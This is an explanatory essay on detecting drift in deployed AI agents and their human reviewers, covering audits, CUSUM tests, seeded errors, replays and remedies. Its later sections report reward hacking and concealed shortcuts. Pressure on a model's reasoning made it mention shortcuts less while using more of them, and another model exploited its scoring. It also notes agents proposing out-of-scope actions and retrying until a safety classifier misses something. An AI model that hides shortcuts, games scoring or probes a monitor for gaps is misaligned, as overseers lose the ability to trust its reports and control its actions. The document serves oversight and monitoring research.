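Earlier near misses are just as hard to find. According to a footnote in the SFMTA's filing, city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline five times during another emergency on 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout. The calls lasted a total of 38 minutes and got no effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted the company. This suggests that the slow hotline in December was partly a known weakness and not only a result of an unusual power cut.

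Companies may have the data but keep it private. Waymo at first treated its count of stopped cars as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes a Waymo representative acknowledging only a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo published the count three weeks later, but the city still lacked the length and location of each stop. Some of this secrecy may protect legitimate business interests, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether stops got longer as the fleet grew.

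Internal documents can change too. A briefing document for Amazon's meeting about its retail failures originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, whose reporters saw both versions. Roytburg reports both the deletion and Amazon's objections to the coverage. The deletion may have corrected a mistake, since Amazon maintains that the recent failures were unrelated. But an investigator with only the final version would not know that anyone had suspected a pattern.

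Changes in permissions matter most when an incident looks sudden. Suppose agents at two companies each delete a customer database in June. At the first company, the agent has had the same access since January, and reviewers have rejected about 10% of its proposed changes every month. At the second, rejections fell from 10% to 1% over the same period, and in April managers cited that fall when they gave the agent permission to delete data. Staff didn't report two smaller deletions in May because they restored the files from backups. A standard incident report would describe both database deletions the same way, although only the second company has evidence of a feedback loop.

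## Measuring drift after deployment

Managers let the agent delete data because reviewers had almost stopped rejecting its proposals. The agent may have improved, but the rejection rate would have fallen in the same way if the reviewers had stopped reading the proposals. To detect drift, a company needs some evidence that does not depend on the interaction between the agent and its reviewers.

Few standards exist for collecting such evidence. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They list detecting drift and capturing feedback loops between people and AI among the unsolved problems. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which they took as a sign that researchers have neglected the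 subject. One participant said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The NIST work collects expert opinion and tests no methods, so companies have to build their own monitoring plans, mostly from older statistical tools.

### Figures that improve as review gets worse

As the Claude Code figures showed, a high approval rate can come from a good agent or from inattentive reviewers.

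Satisfaction ratings fail for a different reason. People can like advice that harms them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality, yet the users rated those conversations favourably. Operators might similarly give high ratings to an agent that never makes them stop and think.

Agreement between agent and reviewers can be perfect even when both are wrong, although it seems a stricter standard. In the escalation example, the two agreed on a rate of 10% when the right rate was 20%.

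These figures are still worth keeping because they are easy to collect and a sudden drop usually has a cause worth finding. User complaints helped OpenAI notice the problem with GPT-4o within days. A rise is harder to interpret, and a company should not widen an agent's permissions because of it.

### A fixed baseline

The baseline should date from before the agent could influence anyone, or as soon after that as possible. For the invented alert-triage company, it would include the written rule about unbooked logins, a few hundred past alerts that analysts had judged without the agent, and the error rate from the first weeks of use. It should also include how long reviewers took at the start and how many planted mistakes they caught, because without those records nobody can later show that their checking has weakened.

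A company that compares each month only with the month before can miss drift. Suppose 2% of an agent's decisions are wrong and the rate grows by a tenth each month. The first rise, from 2% to 2.2%, looks like chance, and so does each rise after it, but after a year the rate is 6.3%.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a paper on how software development changes when systems learn from data, gives a workable way to record a baseline. The team chooses test cases, measures and a limit for each measure, and accepts a system only if it stays within every limit. Because any test uses a finite sample, the team also caps the probability of accepting a system that is actually outside the limits. A system that passed can fail later even if nobody has changed it, because the conditions around it have changed.

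Alenezi therefore wants the test cases and limits to be updated as the environment changes. That makes sense when support staff move to night shifts and a 3 a.m. login stops being suspicious. But analysts who have come to see unbooked logins as routine may sincerely believe that the rule about them is out of date. The company can guard against this by keeping every old version of the test cases and limits, asking someone who does not review the agent's work to approve each change, and recording the outside fact that justified it, such as a new shift pattern. Analysts' growing willingness to accept unbooked logins does not count as an outside fact.

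### Logs of versions, memory and permissions

According to Alenezi, a system's behaviour depends on its code, data, feature definitions (the rules for computing a model's inputs), model, prompts and running environment. Reproducing an old decision requires a record of all six. An agent's log should also list memory and permissions separately, because both can change during normal operation without a software release.

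For each decision, the company would record the model version, the standing instructions, the notes that the agent retrieved and the permissions it held. A copy of the whole memory would not be enough, since only three of its 4,000 notes may have affected the answer. The company would also need to record where each note came from, because a note that an analyst wrote after reading the logs is evidence about the login, while one that an analyst pasted from the agent's explanation adds no new evidence.

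The simplest measure of drift in an agent's scope is a weekly count, taken from the permissions log, of the kinds of action the agent may take without asking. Any increase is real, so the company needs no statistics and only has to check whether somebody decided on it.

Even a good log has gaps. Participants in NIST's workshops said that organisations often do not know which AI services their staff use on personal accounts and devices. An analyst who asks a private chatbot about an alert may bring the chatbot's mistakes into the review without leaving a record.

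### Blind audits

The random sample for a blind audit must include alerts that the agent closed, because errors in those alerts are the least likely to show up in ordinary records. The auditor works from the original logs and writes down a verdict before learning what the agent and the analyst decided. The auditor should treat case notes with caution, because a note under a colleague's name may contain the agent's wording.

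The auditor should preferably not work in the same queue. The experiments on inherited bias suggest that someone who has used the agent for months could repeat its errors even without seeing its answers, and the audit would then count those shared errors as correct decisions.

If the auditor checks 300 random decisions and finds no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. When the auditor finds no errors, three divided by the number of decisions checked approximates the 95% upper limit on the error rate.

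The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If auditors miss one error in five, the limit rises to about 1.25%. The limit also applies only to the whole population the company sampled. If 2% of alerts are remote logins, a random 300 will contain about six. An agent that misjudged a third of remote logins would still get all six right about 9% of the time, so a clean audit is poor evidence about remote logins, where the alert-triage agent has its one fault. The company should draw a separate sample of remote logins and, when estimating the overall error rate, weight each audited case to reflect its chance of selection.

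Rare disasters are even harder to find. If one in 900 closed alerts is a missed attack, auditing 300 of them will find no missed attacks about 72% of the time.

### Detecting a rise in errors

A single audit gives an error rate for one period. To detect a rise in that rate, a company can use a cumulative-sum test, usually called CUSUM, which engineers developed to monitor industrial processes. Each day the company adds the number of errors found to a running score, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the score to zero if it is negative. The test triggers an alarm when the score passes a chosen level.

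Suppose the company audits 50 decisions a day, expects 2% of them to be wrong, and considers 5% unacceptable. That means one error a day on average if all is well and 2.5 if it is not. The best allowance for distinguishing these two rates is

50 × ln(0.98/0.95) / ln[(0.05 × 0.98)/(0.02 × 0.95)] ≈ 1.64

A daily count above 1.64 is evidence for the 5% rate, and a lower count is evidence for the 2% rate. With an alarm level of 4, five days might go as follows.

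| Day | Errors in 50 audits | Errors minus allowance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.64 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.36 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.36 | 4.44 |

None of the first four days would have worried anyone. The alarm sounds on day five, by which time the auditor has found 12 errors in 250 cases, or 4.8%.

Even if the error rate stays at 2%, chance will eventually push the score past 4. A higher alarm level makes these false alarms rarer but delays real ones. The figures below are averages that assume the score starts at zero and errors occur independently.

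| Alarm level | Audit days between false alarms (error rate 2%) | Audit days to detect an error rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 100 | 4.2 |
| 4 | About 260 | 5.4 |
| 5 | About 690 | 6.5 |

At level 4, the company would get roughly one false alarm per working year. A simpler rule, such as an alarm on any day with five or more errors, could produce a similar number of false alarms, but it would take nearly ten days on average to detect the 5% rate. CUSUM is faster because it also uses evidence from moderately bad days.

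The right level depends on how harmful a late alarm would be compared with a wasted investigation. An agent that can delete customer data justifies a lower level than one that drafts reports. More tests also produce more false alarms. A company that runs 20 independent tests at level 4, for different teams and kinds of alert, should expect a false alarm about every 13 audit days. If people get used to dismissing them, fatigue will weaken the monitoring just as it weakens the approvals.

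The test is slow to detect small changes. An increase in the error rate from 2% to 3% takes about 28 audit days to trigger an alarm, because 1.5 errors a day is still below the allowance. A wrong baseline can also cause false alarms. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) points out that many monitoring methods assume exact knowledge of performance before any change, while in practice the team has to estimate it. If the company estimated this agent's error rate at 2% when it had always been 3%, it would get an alarm about every 28 audit days without any drift.

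Fifty audits a day, at ten minutes each, would also occupy one person for more than eight hours. With ten audits a day, the company could run the same test on weekly batches of 50, but detecting the 5% rate would take about 27 working days instead of five or six.

The company should also decide in advance who will trace an alarm to its source and who may restrict the agent in the meantime. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that it was unclear what anyone should do once monitoring had found an anomaly.

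### Outcomes that arrive late

Real outcomes are the best evidence of whether a decision was right, but they can take months to appear. An agent may dismiss an intrusion in February that a customer reports in June. The company should count that error against February, when the agent made the decision, and compare months using only the errors found within the same length of time after each one. Otherwise recent months will look better than older ones because fewer of their errors have been found.

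Outcomes can also mislead when the agent's warnings change them. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem in a simulated hospital. A model predicts which patients will need an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, and doctors can book a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. Appointments that prevent a return make the model's warnings look less accurate than they are. Its predictions that a patient won't return can look more accurate than they are, because doctors give extra care to patients who seem at risk.

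A simulation study compared several versions of CUSUM across 12 settings, each with a sudden change after the 500th patient. One version ignored the effect of the appointments. It was the fastest to detect the change when every patient was affected, but partly because the doctors' response had already made the warnings look worse before the change. In other settings it was among the slowest.

The other versions corrected for the doctors' choices or assigned appointments partly at random. Random assignment gives better evidence in principle, but it sped up detection only when the model had become worse at predicting what happened to patients with an appointment. Doctors in this simulation booked relatively few appointments, so randomisation produced more of these cases. When the model had become worse at predicting what happened to patients without an appointment, randomisation produced fewer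 useful cases and slowed detection.

This is a reason for the alert-triage company to randomise where evidence is scarce. Analysts already investigate every escalated alert, so the company would learn the most by investigating a random sample of the closed ones. To find out whether the agent's interventions prevent harm, the company would separately need the kind of repeated test that *Actions Have Consequences* proposes.

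The most sensitive method in the simulation checked whether the model was overconfident about any group of patients. A company could run a similar check on an agent that states its confidence. Of the alerts that the agent closes with 95% confidence, no more than about 5% should turn out to be wrong, and the same should hold for alerts about remote logins alone. Feng and colleagues warn that failing this check may mean only that the model was badly calibrated from the start, so the company would need to run it before deployment too. Their evidence comes from simulations of one kind of medical prediction, and they recommend that users simulate their own setting before choosing a method.

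### Measuring the reviewers

When reviewers are part of the feedback loop, the company has to measure them too, but most monitoring plans treat them only as a source of measurements.

Review time is the easiest measure to start with, but a month of simple alerts will lower the average, so it is more useful to compare review time with the complexity of the alert. If analysts spend 40 seconds on simple alerts and four minutes on complicated ones in January, but 30 seconds on both in June, they have probably stopped adjusting their effort to the case. The company should define complexity by something the agent doesn't write, such as the number of accounts and machines involved. If it used the length of the agent's explanation, an agent that learned to write shorter explanations would make difficult cases look simple.

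The software can show how analysts spend their review time by recording how often they open the original logs, run a separate search or ask the agent for its source. A fall in these checks is a warning sign, especially in difficult cases, but it doesn't prove carelessness, since an experienced analyst may recognise a common false alarm at a glance.

The override rate is the share of an agent's proposals that operators reject or change. It falls when the agent makes fewer errors or when operators catch fewer of them. In the invented example below, operators never override a correct proposal, so the override rate is the agent's error rate times the share of errors caught.

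| | At the start | Later, with a better agent | Later, with weaker reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rate | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Override rate | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Escaped errors, as a share of all proposals | 1% | 0.5% | 3% |

The override rate halves in both cases, but escaped errors halve in one and triple in the other.

When overrides fall, the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch distinguishes a better agent from weaker review. Seeded errors are known mistakes that the company places in the review queue. If reviewers still catch 80% of them, the agent has probably improved. If they catch only 40%, review has weakened, whether or not the agent has improved. Anthropic's test, which placed a dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts, was in effect a seeded-error test, and it revealed a weakness that the approval rate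 alone could not.

Ten seeds are too few to measure a team's catch rate reliably, because a team that really catches 80% will often score anywhere from 60% to 100%. With 50 seeds, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, which is easily enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 40%.

The agent may have improved while the reviewers got worse at catching errors, so the company also needs a blind audit of the agent's original proposals. Comparing the audit results with the final decisions gives the share of real errors the reviewers caught. This is better evidence than seeded errors provide, but it takes longer to collect because, at an error rate of 2%, 1,000 audited proposals will contain only about 20 errors.

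Seeded errors need to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because reviewers may catch an absurd command every time while still approving unbooked logins. The best seeds are variations on errors that blind audits have found, and they should be mixed with harmless cases that look equally suspicious. The company should also record how often reviewers reject those harmless cases, because a reviewer can catch every seed by rejecting everything.

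If a reviewer approves an error that was seeded as a test, the software must stop it from taking effect. The software must also keep seeded errors out of the agent's memory and training data, or the agent could treat them as precedents. Seeding may make reviewers more alert, which is welcome, but the catch rate would then overstate how well they do without it.

### Changes in what the agent does

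Audits and outcomes take time, but a company can see immediately how often its agent acts, asks or escalates. Suppose the agent at first acts by itself in 80% of cases, asks a person in 15% and escalates in 5%, and later the mix is 88%, 10% and 2%.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence summarises such a change in one number. For each kind of behaviour, we multiply the new share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and then add the results:

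0.88 × ln(0.88/0.80) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.15) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.05) ≈ 0.025

The divergence is measured in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two mixes are identical and grows as they move apart. Swapping the old and new shares would give 0.030, so the company should calculate it in the same direction every time.

Whether a divergence of 0.025 is large depends on the number of cases. Even if nothing had changed, one in 20 samples of 100 cases would show a divergence above about 0.030 by chance. For samples of 1,000 cases, that threshold is 0.003. A divergence of 0.025 is therefore unremarkable in 100 cases but strong evidence of a change in 1,000, as long as the cases are independent, which many near-identical alerts from one faulty machine would not be.

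A real change may still be harmless. The agent may have learned to recognise false alarms that it used to ask about, or that month's alerts may have been easier. But it may also have stopped asking about cases that it should still refer to people. Auditors could check which happened by sampling the kinds of case that the agent used to refer to people and now handles alone. A divergence of zero also does not prove that the agent is working properly, because its mix of actions would stay the same if it began closing alerts about real attacks and escalating an equal number of harmless logins.

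*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) builds a monitoring system around this measure. The system tracks an agent's tool calls separately from the outcomes of its transactions, uses simulation to set an alarm level for each, and adjusts the levels because running two tests raises the chance of a false alarm. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet tested it empirically. They argue that an agent without such monitoring will break at least one limit within hundreds of operations of the first sign of trouble. One of their two sources for that timescale is the simulation study *Agent Drift*, so the timescale should not guide how often a company checks a live agent.

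Marín and Chaudhary let their automatic controls tighten restrictions but never relax them, so that an attacker cannot gradually get the system to accept more. The same precaution would help against operators who find the alarms annoying. But they also describe how a monitor can create its own feedback loop. If it has little data about some group of customers, it may set a strict limit for them and block more of their transactions. It then records the blocked transactions as anomalies, which seem to justify the strict limit. Someone therefore has to audit the blocked cases too.

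### When a measure becomes a target

An agent's written reasoning can be useful for monitoring, as long as nothing rewards the agent for making it look good. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google looked at the effect on shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended.

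Over a small training run that was not part of any production model, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse. If the features in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, undisclosed shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less often, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, which might have increased with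 training anyway.

Developers can unknowingly reward or penalise a model's written reasoning, also called its chain of thought (CoT). Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of one Claude model's written reasoning to the reward calculation. The error had also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. A company that monitors an agent's explanations should therefore find out whether training has ever rewarded or penalised them. If approvals count towards the reward, training has in a sense done this, because reviewers read the explanations before approving. Records of the files the agent opened and the commands it ran are safer evidence, provided the agent cannot edit them.

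People also adapt to being measured. An analyst whose manager tracks review time can leave a ticket open without reviewing it, and one whose manager counts requests for evidence can open logs without reading them. If pay depends on catching seeds, colleagues will warn each other about them or reject sound proposals to be safe. The measures are harder to fake together than separately, because opening logs without reading them does not help anyone catch a well-made seed.

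This monitoring is also surveillance of staff. A log that shows when each analyst opened a file, how long they hesitated and what they missed could be used to discipline them, and tired people might then hide their mistakes instead of reporting them. The logs may also contain customers' private messages. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants struggled to reconcile transparency with privacy. Removing names may not protect privacy, since timestamps and details of an agent's activities can identify the person who used it.

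A company can reduce these risks by telling analysts that it uses seeds, reporting results for teams rather than individuals, deleting detailed records after a fixed period and keeping the results out of pay decisions. These measures sacrifice some detail. A team average of 80% could mean that every analyst catches four seeds in five, or that four analysts catch every seed and a fifth approves everything. The company could also send each analyst their own results privately, which would at least show the fifth analyst that they are missing seeds.

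## Finding the cause and breaking the loop

When a drift alarm sounds, a company knows that errors have probably risen, but not why. It should first limit the harm, for example by withdrawing the agent's permission to close the affected kind of alert. Many organisations may be slow to do this. In an early preview of a 2026 poll, reported in ISACA's *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here*, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Before changing anything else, the company should copy the agent's instructions, notes and permissions, because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

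### Replaying old cases

Suppose auditors at the invented alert-triage company find in June that the agent wrongly closes more unbooked remote logins than it used to. The company has 200 such logins from before the launch, all of which needed escalation. It replays them on the January and June versions of the agent, with all actions disabled and every lookup returning what the logs held at the time.

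If the June version does worse on the same cases, something in the agent has changed. Operators can then swap one part at a time to find which part is responsible. The table gives the number of wrong closures among the 200 logins.

| | No notes | January's notes | June's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January's model | 14 | 8 | 30 |
| June's model | 13 | 9 | 34 |

Replacing January's notes with June's adds 22 errors with the old model and 25 with the new one, while switching to the new model adds at most four, so the notes are the main cause. Switching memory off would cut the June agent's errors from 34 to 13. Restoring January's notes would cut them to nine, because the early notes were useful.

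The company can test whether analysts contributed by rerunning the June agent without the notes that came from their approvals or pasted text. If the errors fall back to about nine, the change required the analysts' influence on the agent. A feedback loop also requires the agent to influence the analysts, so the company would need to test them too.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used replays to study permission checkers, the AI models that allow or block a coding agent's actions. They recorded each proposed action and resubmitted it without carrying it out, changing one condition at a time. One checker wrongly approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds, although the users' requests had not changed. A company that replays each case only once could mistake a chance difference of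 that size for drift.

### Testing people with and without the agent

To test the analysts, the company gives them saved cases and randomly decides which ones include the agent's suggestion. Qualified people who have never worked with the agent judge the same cases without its suggestions.

If analysts make more errors when they see the agent's suggestion, the suggestion is swaying them as they decide. If they do badly with or without it and the newcomers do well, the analysts' own judgement has probably changed. In that case, analysts who have absorbed the agent's bias should make the same mistakes as the agent, while those who have lost skill should make more scattered ones. If analysts do well in the test but miss seeded errors in the live queue, they can still judge but are probably too tired, rushed or trusting to do so.

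To measure how the agent affects current work, which saved cases can't show, the company can send a random 5% of new alerts to analysts who handle them without the agent, then compare error rates using blind audits. The selection must be random because analysts who chose their own cases might keep the hard ones for themselves. A higher error rate in cases handled with the agent means that using it is currently doing harm.

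If both groups have become worse since January, the alerts may have become harder, or the analysts may have carried habits learned from the agent into their unassisted work. If an outsider does well on the same new alerts, the second explanation is more likely. A comparison free of those months of influence would require a randomly chosen team that never uses the agent, which is more expensive than setting aside some cases.

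| Result | Likely source of the change |
|---|---|
| The agent does worse on old cases, and restoring the old model fixes it | Model |
| The agent does worse on old cases, and restoring the old notes fixes it | Memory |
| The agent does as well as before on old cases, but analysts do worse than newcomers | People |
| The agent and the analysts do as well as before on old cases, but everyone does worse on new ones | Environment |

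Several of these can be true at once, and the same swaps work for instructions and permissions.

Withholding the agent is sometimes unsafe. If it blocks intrusions within seconds, sending even 5% of them to a slower analyst could let an attacker in, especially if that analyst is out of practice. The company can instead let the agent act and have a second analyst judge the case without seeing what it did. This tests the analyst's judgement without removing the protection, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. To find that out, the company should withhold the agent only in cases where a delay is harmless and people can reverse a mistake.

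### Locating drift automatically

Software may eventually do some of this diagnosis. Zuniga and colleagues used the 1,918 faulty records in TRACE, their benchmark of household tasks with artificial faults, to train and test models to identify when the behaviour changed, what mechanism changed it, and whether a person, an AI agent, an automatic controller or the layer that enforces rules was responsible.

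On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.81–0.87 at identifying the party responsible for the drift. Always giving the most common answer would score about 0.40. The models scored roughly 0.41–0.51 at identifying the mechanism from ten possibilities. Their estimates of when the drift began were off by four to nine steps on average. In an earlier run, a model found the exact step 98% of the time, but only because the software that inserted the faults had left a trace in the data. Without that trace, it found the exact step 22% of the time.

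These results are encouraging for sudden faults but provide little evidence about feedback loops. The "human" drift in TRACE was a scripted takeover of three to eight steps, which is far easier to see in a log than an analyst gradually reading less. Each record had a single inserted cause, so no model had to recognise a change that the agent and its operator produced together. Zuniga and colleagues did not test the models on a deployed system or with real operators.

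### Matching the remedy to the path

A remedy works only if it weakens an influence that is causing the drift. For example, deleting a bad note will not make tired analysts more attentive, and rest will not help them correct a note that nobody shows them.

| Influence to weaken | Remedy | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer sways people's judgement | Judge first, then see the answer | Trials, with partial success |
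| Routine approvals weaken checking | Fewer and clearer requests | Trials, with mixed results |
| Long sessions tire reviewers | Breaks and rotation | Proposal |
| Supervising replaces practice | Regular work without the agent | Proposal |
| Past approvals widen the agent's scope | Expiring permissions | Proposal |
| Past approvals become precedents | Memory review and rollback | Experiments with simulated reviewers |
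| The agent shapes its own training labels | Independent labels | Theory and experiments with models |

### Thinking before seeing the answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known trial of making people think first. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait for the suggestion, ask for it, or give their own answer before seeing it.

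When the AI was wrong, participants who had to think first still picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who got the explanation immediately. This is a fairly large difference (d = 0.66). But people with no AI were right 49% of the time, so thinking first recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

Making people think first preserved the AI's overall benefit. Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time when they had to think first, 56% with immediate explanations and 42% without AI. However, they found the thinking-first designs more complex than immediate explanations.

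The evidence is weaker for plans that agents present for approval. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks, some with planted errors. People who first answered questions about a plan's assumptions overlooked the fewest errors. They overlooked significantly fewer than people who were asked what would happen if a step changed (Cramér's V = 0.19, a small effect), but not significantly fewer than people who were asked nothing. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a company that chose between the two kinds of question by user ratings would have picked the less effective one.

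*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends forcing people to think at the moment they accept a coding agent's change. It acknowledges that its rule for when to do this has not been tested on changes written by autonomous agents.

### Fewer and clearer approvals

An agent's request can look harmless because it shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains raw invoice rows.

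Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They approved 33% when they also saw the exact action, the user's original restriction and a full log, and 24% when the display linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The linked display's advantage over the plain log was 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People also took about twice as long to decide with the linked display as with the ordinary prompt (33 seconds instead of 16) and approved slightly fewer harmless requests. Because half of the requests were unsafe and sessions lasted about 20 minutes, the trial cannot show whether people would still read the display after hundreds of harmless requests.

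Reducing the number of requests may not make people judge the rest better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a scripted assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task.

| Arrangement | Average number of requests | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| People approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
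| A model approved some actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| People set standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model correctly referred all seven overreaching actions to people, but they approved 46% of them. Results were worst with standing rules, which let participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions.

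After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% interval 8 to 32). Yan assigned some later participants only to the standing-rules group, so the comparison was not fully randomised. The study also lasted about 11 minutes, probably too short to show much benefit from reduced fatigue.

Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation and regular practice without the agent, but give no effect sizes. Breaks probably have a limited effect, since Anthropic's paid testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Practice without the agent could be more valuable, because it maintains skill and provides unassisted cases for diagnosing drift.

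### Undoing changes in the agent

If nobody renews a permission before it expires, the agent returns to a narrower scope. This stops access from building up unnoticed, but people may start approving renewals by reflex too. The company could require a recent blind audit of the relevant actions before each renewal, so that the decision depends on more than the agent's apparent record.

Rolling back memory is harder than deleting one bad note, because other notes and rules may derive from it. In the replay example, the company could restore January's notes and then add back, in batches, later corrections that have independent support, such as a booking record. It should replay the 200 logins after each batch, because even a sensible correction can cause new errors. Whoever reviews the notes also needs the right answers, since an agent got worse in the earlier deletion experiment when a language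 model decided which cases had gone badly.

Independent labels can help even in small numbers. In the earlier escalation example, the right rate was 20%, but an agent with a loop gain of 0.9 settled at 10%. If a tenth of its training labels came from blind audits that were right on average, it would settle at about 15%, and if half did, at about 19%. The audited labels reduce both the error that analysts add each month and the share of the old error that survives retraining.

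### Replacing approvals or improving them

Some security specialists think people should approve far fewer actions. In *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, Witts (2026) quotes Francis deSousa, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as saying that a human in the loop is "just too slow" for much of the defence against attacks by AI agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports a similar view. Google has an interest in this argument because it sells automated security, but the point about speed is convincing when a break-in takes seconds. It is less convincing when the decision is whether to let an agent delete a database and nothing is urgent.

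Mitchell and colleagues would instead redesign the work so that people have the time, skill and incentive to judge. They accept automated checks for anything that requires no judgement. Security leaders quoted in IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) also favour combining task-specific permissions and audit trails for agents with human oversight of high-risk actions. Much of the dispute is therefore about which actions still need a person.

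Ordinary software can enforce fixed limits, so enforcement doesn't weaken through fatigue or persuasion. But someone has to foresee the danger and write a rule the software can apply. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) points out that no permission pattern in Claude Code can enforce an instruction like "never commit secrets", because whether a commit breaks it depends on what the file contains. Automated checks also work best where programs can verify the result. Reid and colleagues contrast software, where errors surface quickly, with law, where a qualified person has to assess the work.

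### Claude Code's automated reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode is the largest practical test of the automated approach described here. By November 2026, it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The agent can read files and edit those in its project folder without review, while a classifier checks most other actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the classifier, and removes tool output because it might contain hostile instructions.

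The classifier works in two stages. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full system blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate on the 52 real cases of overstepping, from 6.6% to the 17% mentioned earlier. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

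Even a 0.4% false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 actions will include ten dangerous ones. The classifier will block about eight of those and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks will be mistakes.

Yang and colleagues found much higher error rates on deliberately ambiguous software tasks. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of authorised ones. The checkers in competing products Qwen Code and Codex approved 80% and 93% of their own agents' out-of-scope actions. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old files without saying whose, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's files.

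The main problem was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the tools' output. When the researchers added the rules to the requests, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer authorised actions. Stronger models did not reliably help. One model's recorded misses fell from ten to one only because it refused to answer and the software treated each refusal as a block. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

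This is good evidence that people should state an agent's limits clearly before it starts. But the researchers knew the right answers when they wrote those limits, and most of Yan's participants avoided committing in advance. So someone who knows the systems well should write the limits, rather than each user.

### What loop an automated reviewer creates

An automated reviewer can be part of a feedback loop even though it doesn't get tired. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but interpreted the user's earlier consent, such as approval of a similar action, too broadly. One careless approval can therefore make the classifier more permissive later in the session.

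There is also a loop between the classifier and the agent. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Retrying usually saves time, but each attempt gives the agent another chance to find a harmful action that the classifier misses. If developers rewarded agents for finishing tasks under such a classifier, training could favour those actions. Cursor's Composer similarly learned to exploit its scoring, though Anthropic does not report this happening with auto mode.

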